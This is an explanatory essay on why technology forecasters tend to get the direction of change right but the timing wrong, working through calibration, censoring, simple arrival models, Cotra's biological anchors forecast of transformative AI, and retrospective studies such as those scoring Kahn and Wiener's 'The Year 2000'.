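# Why domain experts get dates wrong while getting directions right

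## What it means to get the direction right and the date wrong

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, medicines and methods will exist, and when. Many people believe that experts in a technology can usually predict what is coming but are much worse at predicting when.

Accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Two years after that remark, the brothers flew the first successful aeroplane. Great Aviation Quotes traces the line to this speech, but Wilbur was speaking from memory, and other versions exist. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces his written account of the same moment. The 1901 glider had produced too little lift, and the brothers went home thinking their experiments a failure, even though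 they had just broken the distance record for gliding. In this account, Wilbur predicted that men would fly at some time, but that it "would not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

Nobody wrote the remark down in 1901, so the number fifty is not very reliable. The written account is more useful because it contains both a correct prediction, that men would fly, and an incorrect one, that they would not do so while the Wrights were alive.

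### Terms

A direction forecast is a prediction, with no deadline, that something will happen or that a quantity will rise or fall. "Men will fly" is one. A dated forecast names a year, or gives a probability that the thing will arrive by a given year. Lead time is the number of years from a forecast to the predicted or actual arrival. If we read Wilbur's remark as a forecast of flight in 1951, its predicted lead time was fifty years and its actual lead time was two. Date error is the predicted year minus the actual year, here 1951 − 1903 = +48. It is positive when the forecast was too late and negative when it was too early.

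Calculating a forecast's error in years requires an actual year, and there is often more than one candidate. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* puts the brothers' best flight of December 1903 at 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had a machine that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour, which the magazine counts as the first practical powered aeroplane. The choice between 1903 and 1905 hardly matters for a forecast that missed by almost half a century, but it could change the verdict on one with a lead time of three years from "too late" to "too early".

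Much of this ambiguity comes from confusing feasibility, when a thing can first be done, with deployment, when a regulator approves it, a firm sells it or many people use it. Digital music shows how far apart the two can be. According to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), MP3 compression had solved the engineering problem of moving songs across a network, and Napster, the early file-sharing service, proved that people wanted it, but licences, payment systems and the record labels' consent were still missing. A legal market developed later around Apple's iPod and iTunes, and streaming came after that. An engineer who predicted a date for "music over the internet" could have been right about when it became feasible but years off about when streaming arrived.

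A year alone also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. One forecaster may name the year by which arrival is more likely than not, while another names the year by which it is nearly certain. Stating a probability with the year removes this ambiguity and allows two kinds of check.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 90% likely, about 90% of them occur. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he described a typical failure, in which events happened about 70% of the time when his experts were 90% confident.

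The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Zero is perfect. Suppose that in 2015 an engineer gives three probabilities for arrival by the end of 2020: 90% for a new battery, 80% for a vaccine and 70% for a drone delivery service. The battery and the drones arrive in time and the vaccine does not. The squared gaps are

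- battery: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- vaccine: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64
- drones: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

and their average is 0.247. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the engineer did barely better than a shrug. Now let the vaccine arrive in 2022. Had the deadline been the end of 2022, the same three probabilities would have scored 0.047, which is excellent. The engineer was right that all three were coming, and one date two years out took away almost all the credit. (Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, which needs dozens of forecasts at each level of confidence.)

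### Three claims in one

"Experts get dates wrong" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The noise claim is that experts' dates scatter widely around the truth, some early and some late. A large set of forecasts whose date errors were small relative to their lead times would refute it, for example if forecasts for ten years ahead mostly missed by a year or less. Evidence for the claim can appear before the predicted event happens, because forecasts that contradict each other cannot all be right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) observed that predicted dates for human-level AI differed by a century or so, which makes many of them wrong by decades whatever the true date. It added that the predictions taken together might still be informative. Some of the spread may also come from people picturing different events. One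 researcher it quotes took the question to be when machines could do around 80% of human jobs, while another had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly human principles. Agreement among experts would not by itself refute the noise claim, since they may all share one mistake.

The bias claim is that date errors run mostly in one direction, and people who hold it usually mean that experts predict dates that are too early. A fairly chosen sample would refute the claim if it had as many late predictions as early ones and a median date error near zero. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts as a general impression that experts are too early, citing the underwater cities and helicopter commutes that never came, but denies that this holds everywhere. Railways, cars, computers and mobile phones all did better than expected, sometimes surprising their own inventors.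 Those surprises were about how far the technologies spread, but they also bear on dates, because a technology that spreads more than expected reaches any given number of users sooner than expected.

Noise and bias can occur separately. Date errors of −10, −9, +9 and +10 years are noisy but unbiased, because they average zero. Errors of −6, −5, −5 and −4 years are biased but hardly noisy, and anyone who knew of the bias could correct for it by adding five years to each forecast.

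The comparison claim is that experts are worse at dates than some other method, such as extending a past trend or asking skilled generalist forecasters. Testing it requires answers from both the experts and the other method to the same questions, and the claim is false if the experts do as well or better. An expert's miss of twenty years doesn't support the claim if the trend line missed by thirty. The source usually cited is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, about 280 volunteers whose work involved forecasting made about 28,000 predictions for it. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the book that simple algorithms beat the experts and the experts beat other people, a more careful reading than the popular summary that experts are terrible. Tetlock's participants were economists, political scientists, intelligence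 analysts and journalists, so the result does not necessarily apply to engineers predicting dates for their own inventions.

### Amara's law

The best-known version of the bias claim is that we "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, the longtime head of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank.

It is unclear who said it first. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates Amara's sentence to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found the occasion uncertain and reported that colleagues placed it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was in print by 1965. In *Libraries of the Future*, the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He did not claim the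 idea as his own, calling it a "modern maxim". Bill Gates's version, from the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, uses two years and ten years instead. WIST (2023), a quotation archive, credits Gates only with that wording and traces similar phrases to the 1960s.

Amara's law is about effects, but it has implications for dates. If people expect too much of the next few years and too little of the next few decades, their dates will be too early for near events and too late for distant ones. The law therefore implies that the sign of the date error changes as the lead time grows, not that experts are always too early.

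The early history of flight can be made to fit a pattern in which short-range predictions come too early and long-range ones too late. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), written on 1 January, Wilbur recalled that two years earlier three figures in French aviation had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months. In his view it still had not. His own 1901 forecast that flight was fifty years away failed after two years. Ten months after the letter, he told a Paris audience that this failure had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction since. Yet in the letter he stood by a prediction that anyone else would need "at least five years" to solve the problem of flight independently, which is harder to judge. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* records that twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman won a prize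 in France for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre. If that was a solution, Wilbur had probably been too late again, but if a solution meant half an hour in the air, as the Wrights had managed in 1905, Farman's flight didn't show that the prediction was wrong.

Licklider counts five years as the long run, Gates places it between the short run and the long run, and Amara gives no figures. Without a stated crossover between the two, the law can be made to fit almost any error after the fact. A test would have to fix the crossover beforehand, sort forecasts by lead time, and check whether the short-range ones gave dates that were too early and the long-range ones gave dates that were too late. If early and late errors were unrelated to lead time, the law would be false.

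Digitopoly offers a mechanism for the law. Designers focus on the technology and overlook the procurement rules, compatibility checks, training needs and settled routines of the organisations that have to adopt it, so early adoption disappoints. Later, thousands of firms experiment in parallel and build on one another's results, and nobody could have predicted the combined effect at the start. Both parts of this explanation concern deployment, so they give much less reason to expect errors about feasibility.

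### Why the claim is hard to test

The popular view that experts get directions right is nearly impossible to disprove. "People will live in underwater cities" has not come true, but it has no deadline, so it has not failed either. Without a deadline, only a claim that something cannot happen is easy to prove wrong. Business Jet Traveler attributes one such claim to Lord Kelvin, who is said to have stated in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. It was disproved eight years later. Forecasts that a quantity will rise or fall are a little easier to test, and knowledgeable people have done badly at them. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, observers have predicted for about two centuries that better communications would reduce travel, and travel has grown each time. Many also expected the railway to replace the horse, but the number of horses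 in Britain kept rising until 1905. A generous judge could still say that the horse did decline eventually and that only the date was wrong.

Experts judge themselves this generously too, giving up the date but keeping the theory behind it. Tetlock catalogued the defences they used when events went against their forecasts, and CXO Advisory's summary of *Expert Political Judgment* lists "off on timing" among them, along with the close call and bad luck.

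A recent example is *The Long Boom*, a 1997 cover story in *Wired* magazine that predicted decades of prosperity and a human landing on Mars by 2020. Its co-author Peter Leyden later wrote that the broad story had "pretty much played out", and that Mars "might take another decade or so". In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf objects that people who reinterpret their predictions to have been right all along will never learn anything from them. The defence that an event is merely late is not always an excuse, since some events are. It becomes respectable when the forecaster sets a new deadline and agrees that missing it would count as a failed prediction.

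The Mars example also shows a problem that would remain even if every expert were candid. Nobody has landed there, so we can't yet calculate the date error of the 1997 forecast. At the end of 2026, we know only that it will be −7 years or worse. Statisticians call this censoring, and it can make unbiased forecasts look biased. For example, a researcher might score six hypothetical forecasts, all made in 2000, at the end of 2020.

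| Forecast | Predicted year | Actual year | Date error | Arrived by end of 2020? | Predicted year passed by end of 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2014 | −4 | yes | yes |
| B | 2012 | 2008 | +4 | yes | yes |
| C | 2018 | 2024 | −6 | no | yes |
| D | 2024 | 2018 | +6 | yes | no |
| E | 2016 | 2026 | −10 | no | yes |
| F | 2026 | 2016 | +10 | yes | no |

Over all six the errors cancel. These experts miss by almost seven years on average and have no bias in either direction.

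The researcher cannot see that in 2020. Counting only events that have arrived leaves A, B, D and F, with an average error of +4. The experts look too late because the events they predicted too early are still missing. Counting only forecasts whose predicted year has passed leaves A, B, C and E, three of which were too early. C and E cannot now arrive before 2021, so the average forecast is already at least two years too early, and the average error will reach −4 once both have arrived. D and F, which were too late, are excluded because their predicted years have not yet passed. Requiring both conditions leaves A and B, whose errors average zero. Each misses by only four years, so the experts seem more precise than they are.

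Scoring probability forecasts before their deadline causes the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. A question set that includes such early resolutions contains too many events that happened, which makes cautious forecasters look worse than they were.

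Evaluators can correct this by finalizing the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, keeping events that have not happened and recording what is known about them ("−3 or worse" for C), and scoring each probability at its own deadline.

None of this helps if the list of predictions is biased. Collections of famous bad predictions include only failures, and people remember Wilbur's remark because it was so wrong. Public forecasts of AI may instead be biased towards early dates, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field and predictions of something soon are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that using voluntary statements instead of surveys made the median date less than a decade earlier, and that using groups selected for optimism made it around two decades earlier.

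## Why a date is harder to predict than a direction

Even an honest expert who knows a field thoroughly can miss a date by decades. To predict a direction, the expert only needs to know that something is possible and that people will keep working on it. The date also depends on how fast the work goes, and a modest mistake about speed can shift it by many years. Simple models of how technologies arrive show where these mistakes come from and whether they make the predicted date too early or too late.

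### A constant chance each year

If a breakthrough has a constant hazard, or rate of arrival, of 5% a year, the probability that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−0.05t). For fifty years that is 92%, so an expert who says "we'll have it within fifty years" is fairly safe.

To find the time by which arrival has probability p, turn the formula round: t = −ln(1 − p)/0.05.

- 10% likely: 2.1 years
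- 50% likely: 13.9 years
- 90% likely: 46.1 years

The middle 80% of possible dates therefore runs from about 2 to 46 years. An expert who knew the hazard exactly and named the median, 14 years, would come within five years of the true date only a quarter of the time. Further study would not improve the forecast, because in this model the hazard is the only information available about the date.

An error in the estimated hazard rate also affects the predicted date more than the predicted direction. If the true rate is 2.5%, arrival within fifty years is still 71% likely, and if it is 10%, arrival is more than 99% likely. Predicting arrival within fifty years is the better bet at either rate, but the median wait is 28 years at the lower rate and 7 at the higher.

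Under this model, if twenty years pass without a breakthrough, the median wait is still fourteen more years, so a researcher can correctly say "about fourteen years" for two decades, even though it sounds foolish. The average wait is 20 years, longer than the median because a few waits are very long. An expert who always names the average will predict too late a date 63% of the time, even though the errors average zero.

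Few real hazards stay constant for decades. The model fits best where everything depends on a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

### A threshold on a trend

Other technologies arrive when something measurable becomes large enough or cheap enough, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Let x₀ be today's level, K the level needed and g the continuous growth rate. The threshold falls when x₀e^(gT) = K, which gives

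T = ln(K/x₀)/g

Closing a thousandfold gap takes ln 1000 / g = 6.91 / g years. If growth is 30% a year, g is ln 1.3 = 0.262 and the wait is 26 years. If growth is 200% a year, a tripling, g is ln 3 = 1.10 and the wait is just over 6 years. Two experts who disagreed only about the growth rate would both predict success, but their dates would be twenty years apart.

An error in K has a limited effect on the predicted wait because the formula uses only K's logarithm. If the gap is really ten-thousandfold, the wait at 30% growth rises from 26 years to 35. The wait is inversely proportional to g, so an expert whose estimate of g is twice the true value will predict half the true wait.

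### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a more elaborate threshold model to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the growing quantity in her model was effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms.

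Cotra based the threshold on biology. Her low anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which she adjusted to about 10²⁸ operations. Her high anchor was all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending would rise up to a cap. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, with a median of 2052.

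The blogger Scott Alexander compared these inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026. The assumptions about spending and the price of computation held up well, but the one about algorithms did not. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. By his account, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

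A stripped-down calculation shows what this did to the date. Alexander puts the largest training run of 2020 at about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's middle anchor was about 3 × 10³⁴. The gap is 3 × 10¹¹, and its logarithm is 26.4. At 3.6-fold growth the wait is 26.4/1.28, or 20.6 years, which gives 2041. At 10.7-fold growth it is 26.4/2.37, or 11.1 years, which gives 2031. Correcting only the algorithmic figure raises 3.6 to 8.3 and shortens the wait to 12.5 years, so that one input accounts for about eight of the nine and a half years. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow down and gave some weight to higher anchors.)

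In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra concluded that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. In the simple calculation, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the predicted date by less than two years.

Cotra knew that the algorithmic figure was weak. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, and in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her release note, she called her estimates "very much in flux". Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Alexander replies that the benchmark understated progress,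 because it was an easy task with few gains left and efficiency rises faster on hard ones. He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who objected that Cotra had entered single values for growth instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Doubt about an input widens the range of predicted dates only if it is included in the calculation.

The 200% figure is uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain among frontier models at about ninefold, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the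 Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, for how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls once some model has reached it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collected estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

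The table puts some of these rates into the simple calculation, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the measured figure that Alexander uses.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 17 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 15 years |
| 2.7-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 12 years |
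| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 5 years |

Every central estimate here is higher than Cotra's, so she almost certainly underestimated the rate of progress, but it is unclear by how much. Even though these estimates measure past progress using data that Cotra did not have, they give dates ten years apart. The last row would put the crossing in 2025, which suggests that a catch-up rate does not apply to the frontier, or that the threshold was wrong.

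Progress may not even have a steady rate to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single switch, from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. If progress depends on rare switches like this one, extending the past rate means guessing when the next switch will come, and the threshold model becomes more like the model of constant chance.

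Alexander may also overstate the effect of the corrected growth figures. He reports that they move the date in Davidson's model to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* works through such a correction and finds that faster growth alone moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also requires a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems can already do. The paper puts the model's original growth rate at 2.5-fold a year, which would have given 2049 instead of 2041 in the simple calculation.

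*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that Cotra also got the threshold badly wrong, and that averaging several guesses is useless if the method behind them has no connection to the answer. Alexander thinks this mattered little, since the extreme anchors roughly cancel and the plausible ones lie in the middle. That defends the median, but a bad choice among the anchors could have caused a larger error than the algorithmic figure did, because they span thirteen powers of ten, or 23 years at 3.6-fold annual growth.

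Only the inputs can be scored so far, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived and her median date can't yet be checked. When Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which also change. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

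### Steps in sequence

Some technologies arrive only after several steps are completed in sequence, so the total wait is the sum of the time each step takes. A new battery might need three years to reach a working laboratory cell, two for a pilot production line, two for safety certification and four for a factory, for a total of eleven years. A chemist who thinks only of the cell and the pilot line will predict five years, a date error of −6 years. Since no step takes less than zero time, forgetting one can only make the forecast too early. New drugs go through a similar sequence of trials.

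A forecaster can account for every step and still predict too early a date. Suppose there are four steps, and each takes two years if it goes well and seven if it goes badly, with an 80% chance of going well. Adding up the most likely durations gives eight years, but all four steps go well only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so this forecast is too early 59% of the time. The average total is twelve years and the median is thirteen. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, would make this worse.

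Forecasters can also be too pessimistic if they carelessly turn a long list of steps into a probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including suitable algorithms, cheap robots, enough chips and electricity, and no derailment by war or regulation. It gives each condition a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones have been met, and multiplies all ten to get 0.4%.

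Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low number. Ten conditions at 90% each come to only 35%. The method goes wrong if it overlooks ways round a step or ignores how success at one step makes later steps easier. They argued that they had avoided both errors. Their steps were generic, and they assumed, for example, that a world on course for transformative AI would build chip factories far faster than today's.

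Their result stays low even if any single factor is wrong. Raising the lowest factor, the 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour, to 50% brings the product only to 1.2%. A mistake shared by all ten factors could raise it much more. If each factor were half as far from 100% as they thought, the product would be 12%, thirty times higher. Underestimating how much capable AI would speed up everything else could be such a mistake. They still agreed with their opponents on the direction, since they thought such AI was possible and gave it a substantially higher chance after 2043.

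### Several routes to the same result

Often a goal can be reached by any one of several routes, so it arrives when the first of them succeeds. If three independent routes each have a hazard of 2% a year, any one alone has a median wait of 35 years, but together they have a hazard of 6% and a median wait of just under 12 years. A specialist who judges one route perfectly and overlooks the other two will name a date 23 years later than the true median. The chance of success within twenty years is 33% for the single route and 70% for the three together.

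The gain from having several possible routes depends on how independent they are. Three designs for an electric aircraft that all need the same lighter battery, which has yet to be developed, are closer to one route than to three.

Cotra's forecast covered only one route to transformative AI, training a single large model with methods like those of 2020, so Epoch AI describes its date as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any route. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objected that if existing methods were going to pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then, so the date should be earlier whether or not existing methods succeeded quickly. Cotra's date is too late on either of two accounts of what happened. Alexander, who considers Yudkowsky's reasoning basically right, thinks existing methods turned out to be the fast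 route. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts a recent technique, letting models compute for longer while they answer, as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of early arrival, because it left out bottlenecks such as regulation, and understated the chance of arrival by later dates, because it left out other routes that researchers would probably have found by then. These omissions may explain Amara's law. Over a few years, alternatives don't have time to mature, and forgotten steps make forecasts too early. Over several decades, people get through those steps and find new routes, so forecasts turn out too late. If so, when forecasts switch from too early to too late depends on how long the steps take and how many groups are looking for other routes.

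### What expertise supplies

Engineers know what the laws of physics allow, which designs have failed and what remains to be solved, which is most of what they need to predict a technology's direction. The date also depends on when somebody will fund the work, what regulators will permit, whether customers want the product and when people in other fields will invent the missing parts. An engineer may know little more about these than any other well-informed person.

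In *Timing Technology*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that forecasters are often right about what will become possible and popular, but that when it becomes practical depends on bottlenecks, and nobody can predict when those will be resolved. Usually the only way to bet on an idea is to start a company, which fails if it starts too early. Waiting for proof is no safer, because optimists keep trying and one of them will succeed first. Knowing the direction is therefore of little use to a forecaster. Society benefits, however, because repeated attempts reveal when an idea has become practical and failed prototypes show which bottleneck to work on.

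Virtual reality is one of Branwen's examples. People foresaw it in the 1950s, but expensive attempts failed for decades. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. Branwen argues that no headset project could have solved that problem, because small screens became cheap through the manufacture of billions of smartphones. To predict when headsets would succeed, an expert in 1990 would have had to predict when smartphones would arrive. Even then, the prediction would have been off by some years. Facebook bought Palmer Luckey's company Oculus, which made the Rift headset, in 2014. Luckey said that anyone could have built the Rift for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention.

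Pets.com sold pet food online and raised roughly $300 million before its shares became worthless. Its backers were right that Americans would buy dog food over the internet. Chewy, a later company in the same business, was worth about $30 billion by mid-2021.

These stories show that a correct direction can come with a useless date, but not how often. Branwen mostly starts with things that eventually succeeded and looks back for people who tried too soon. That method misses ideas that experts widely expected but that never worked. It is also bound to find early errors, because everyone who tried before the success was early. He admits that survivorship and hindsight explain part of the pattern.

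Branwen's best evidence is Stewart Brand's *The Media Lab* (1988), which described what researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building and what they expected to follow. Reading it decades later, Branwen found their expectations remarkably accurate about what would happen but often some years off about when. However, he did not count hits and misses, and he chose the book knowing how events had turned out. He contrasts it with Clifford Stoll's *Silicon Snake Oil*, whose scepticism about the internet proved misplaced. Stoll knew computer networks well, so his book also shows that a knowledgeable person can get the direction wrong.

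A company's failure is a poor measure of date error because it can have causes other than bad timing. Branwen himself blames the collapse of the satellite-phone network Iridium on its owner's bad decisions, and Pets.com might have failed in a mature market too. He also gives no predicted year for most of his cases, so their date error can't be calculated.

One example avoids some of these problems because it records what experts believed about a bottleneck at the time. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported fair agreement among his colleagues that hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. Branwen estimates that their computers were at least a million times too weak. These AI experts had misjudged an input that another industry supplied.

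### Incentives

Experts may also have reasons to name an early date. Luckey said that virtual reality researchers had known about the faults of their headsets for decades, but nobody wants to publish a paper concluding that "we should just not have a job for 20 years". Funders may pay now for something they expect in five years, but have a reason to wait if they expect it in twenty.

Selection can distort the public record even when every forecaster is honest. Five engineers might estimate the wait for a technology that is really ten years away at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. These estimates are noisy but unbiased. If only the two engineers who expect success within eight years start companies and talk to journalists, the public hears an average of 5.5 years, a date error of −4.5 years. AI Impacts suspected this kind of selection in public forecasts of AI.

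Other incentives delay dates or keep them where they are. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra worried that she was moving too slowly towards earlier dates because a large revision would make readers think less of her past judgement. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argued more harshly that a bureaucracy can commission a long report from a sincere author and still get a conclusion that does not shock it. On that view, the forecast of 2052 was late because an earlier date would have seemed less respectable.

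Experts can have motives for both kinds of error, so it is too easy to pick a motive that fits after the fact. The evidence above is testimony, and some of it comes from interested parties. Luckey, for example, was explaining why other people had failed to build what he later sold. A proper test would ask the same researchers for a date twice, once when funding depended on the answer and once in private. Until someone runs that test, incentives are a good reason to distrust the dates in grant applications and investor pitches, but a weaker reason to distrust answers to an anonymous survey.

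### Which way the errors should run

Forecasts are likely to be too early when experts forget steps, add up the most likely durations, need to attract money, or listen mainly to optimists. They are likely to be too late when experts overlook routes, underestimate growth, set thresholds too high, or hesitate to revise an old forecast. Chance produces errors in both directions. The threshold formula doesn't favor early or late dates, and an expert who overestimates growth will be too early by the same logic that probably made Cotra too late.

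If these mechanisms are the important ones, whether predicted dates are too early or too late should depend on the type of technology. They should be too early when several organisations must act in sequence before anyone can use the technology, which is typical of deployment. They should be too late when many groups are pursuing the same feat by different methods with quickly improving tools, which is more typical of feasibility.

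## Old technology forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers have compared old forecasts with what happened to find out how often experts make these mistakes. The largest such effort began as a project for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a record of past accuracy to judge new forecasting methods against. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a consultancy called the Tauri Group first checked 310 forecasts. By August 2012, its analysts had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and determined the outcomes of 1,055.

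### Whether and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) drew on this project to compare forecasts by nine attributes, including method, lead time, field and publication type. Only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count. They excluded forecasts with lead times above twenty years as outliers. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates as 38–39% for lead times of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

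The constant-chance model provides a rough standard for judging these rates. Under that model, an expert who knew the hazard exactly and forecast the median date would land in the 30% window 21% of the time, whatever the hazard, and no other choice of date would do better than about 22%. Forecasters looking up to ten years ahead did much better than that, so they must have known something about speed. Beyond ten years they did worse. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the model assumes that every event eventually happens, while some of the events they forecast may never have happened.

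Expert forecasts predicted the most events that had happened by the time of scoring, while quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, produced the most accurate forecasts overall. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is the most direct support for the popular view that experts get directions right and dates wrong, but the two methods were used on different questions. Extending a trend requires a series of past measurements, so people mostly do it for things that already have a steady record, such as computer speed, and ask experts about everything else. Some of the advantage of trend lines on dates may therefore come from easier questions.

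Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, makes a similar complaint about the scoring studies he found. Almost none was designed to show which factor made the forecasts accurate, and few had a baseline to show how hard the questions were. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing. He commissioned the same team to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts and found that hard to learn from too.

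Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. This counts against the simple claim that forecasters are biased towards early dates. However, if the count left out events that had not yet happened, it missed some forecasts that were too early, and the true balance leans towards early dates. An even split overall could also hide opposite biases in different fields.

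### Lists with a single deadline

Other studies score a list of predictions that all have the same deadline. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.

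By that standard, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges gave high marks to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with at most half in any other field. Albright attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which already existed in 1967 and which people could extend. If he is right, the forecasters did well where the threshold model applied and its growth rate was already visible.

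Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen. He admits that the sentence could mean something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between one to five and five to one (17% to 83%). The main hundred should therefore all have been above 83%. If they had put 90% on each of the hundred and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

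The result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a single deadline can show that a forecast was too early but not that it was too late. For example, an innovation that Kahn and Wiener expected in 1995 but that arrived in 1975 counts as a success because it came before 2000. Kahn and Wiener were also generalists who surveyed every field, so their record is weak evidence about specialists.

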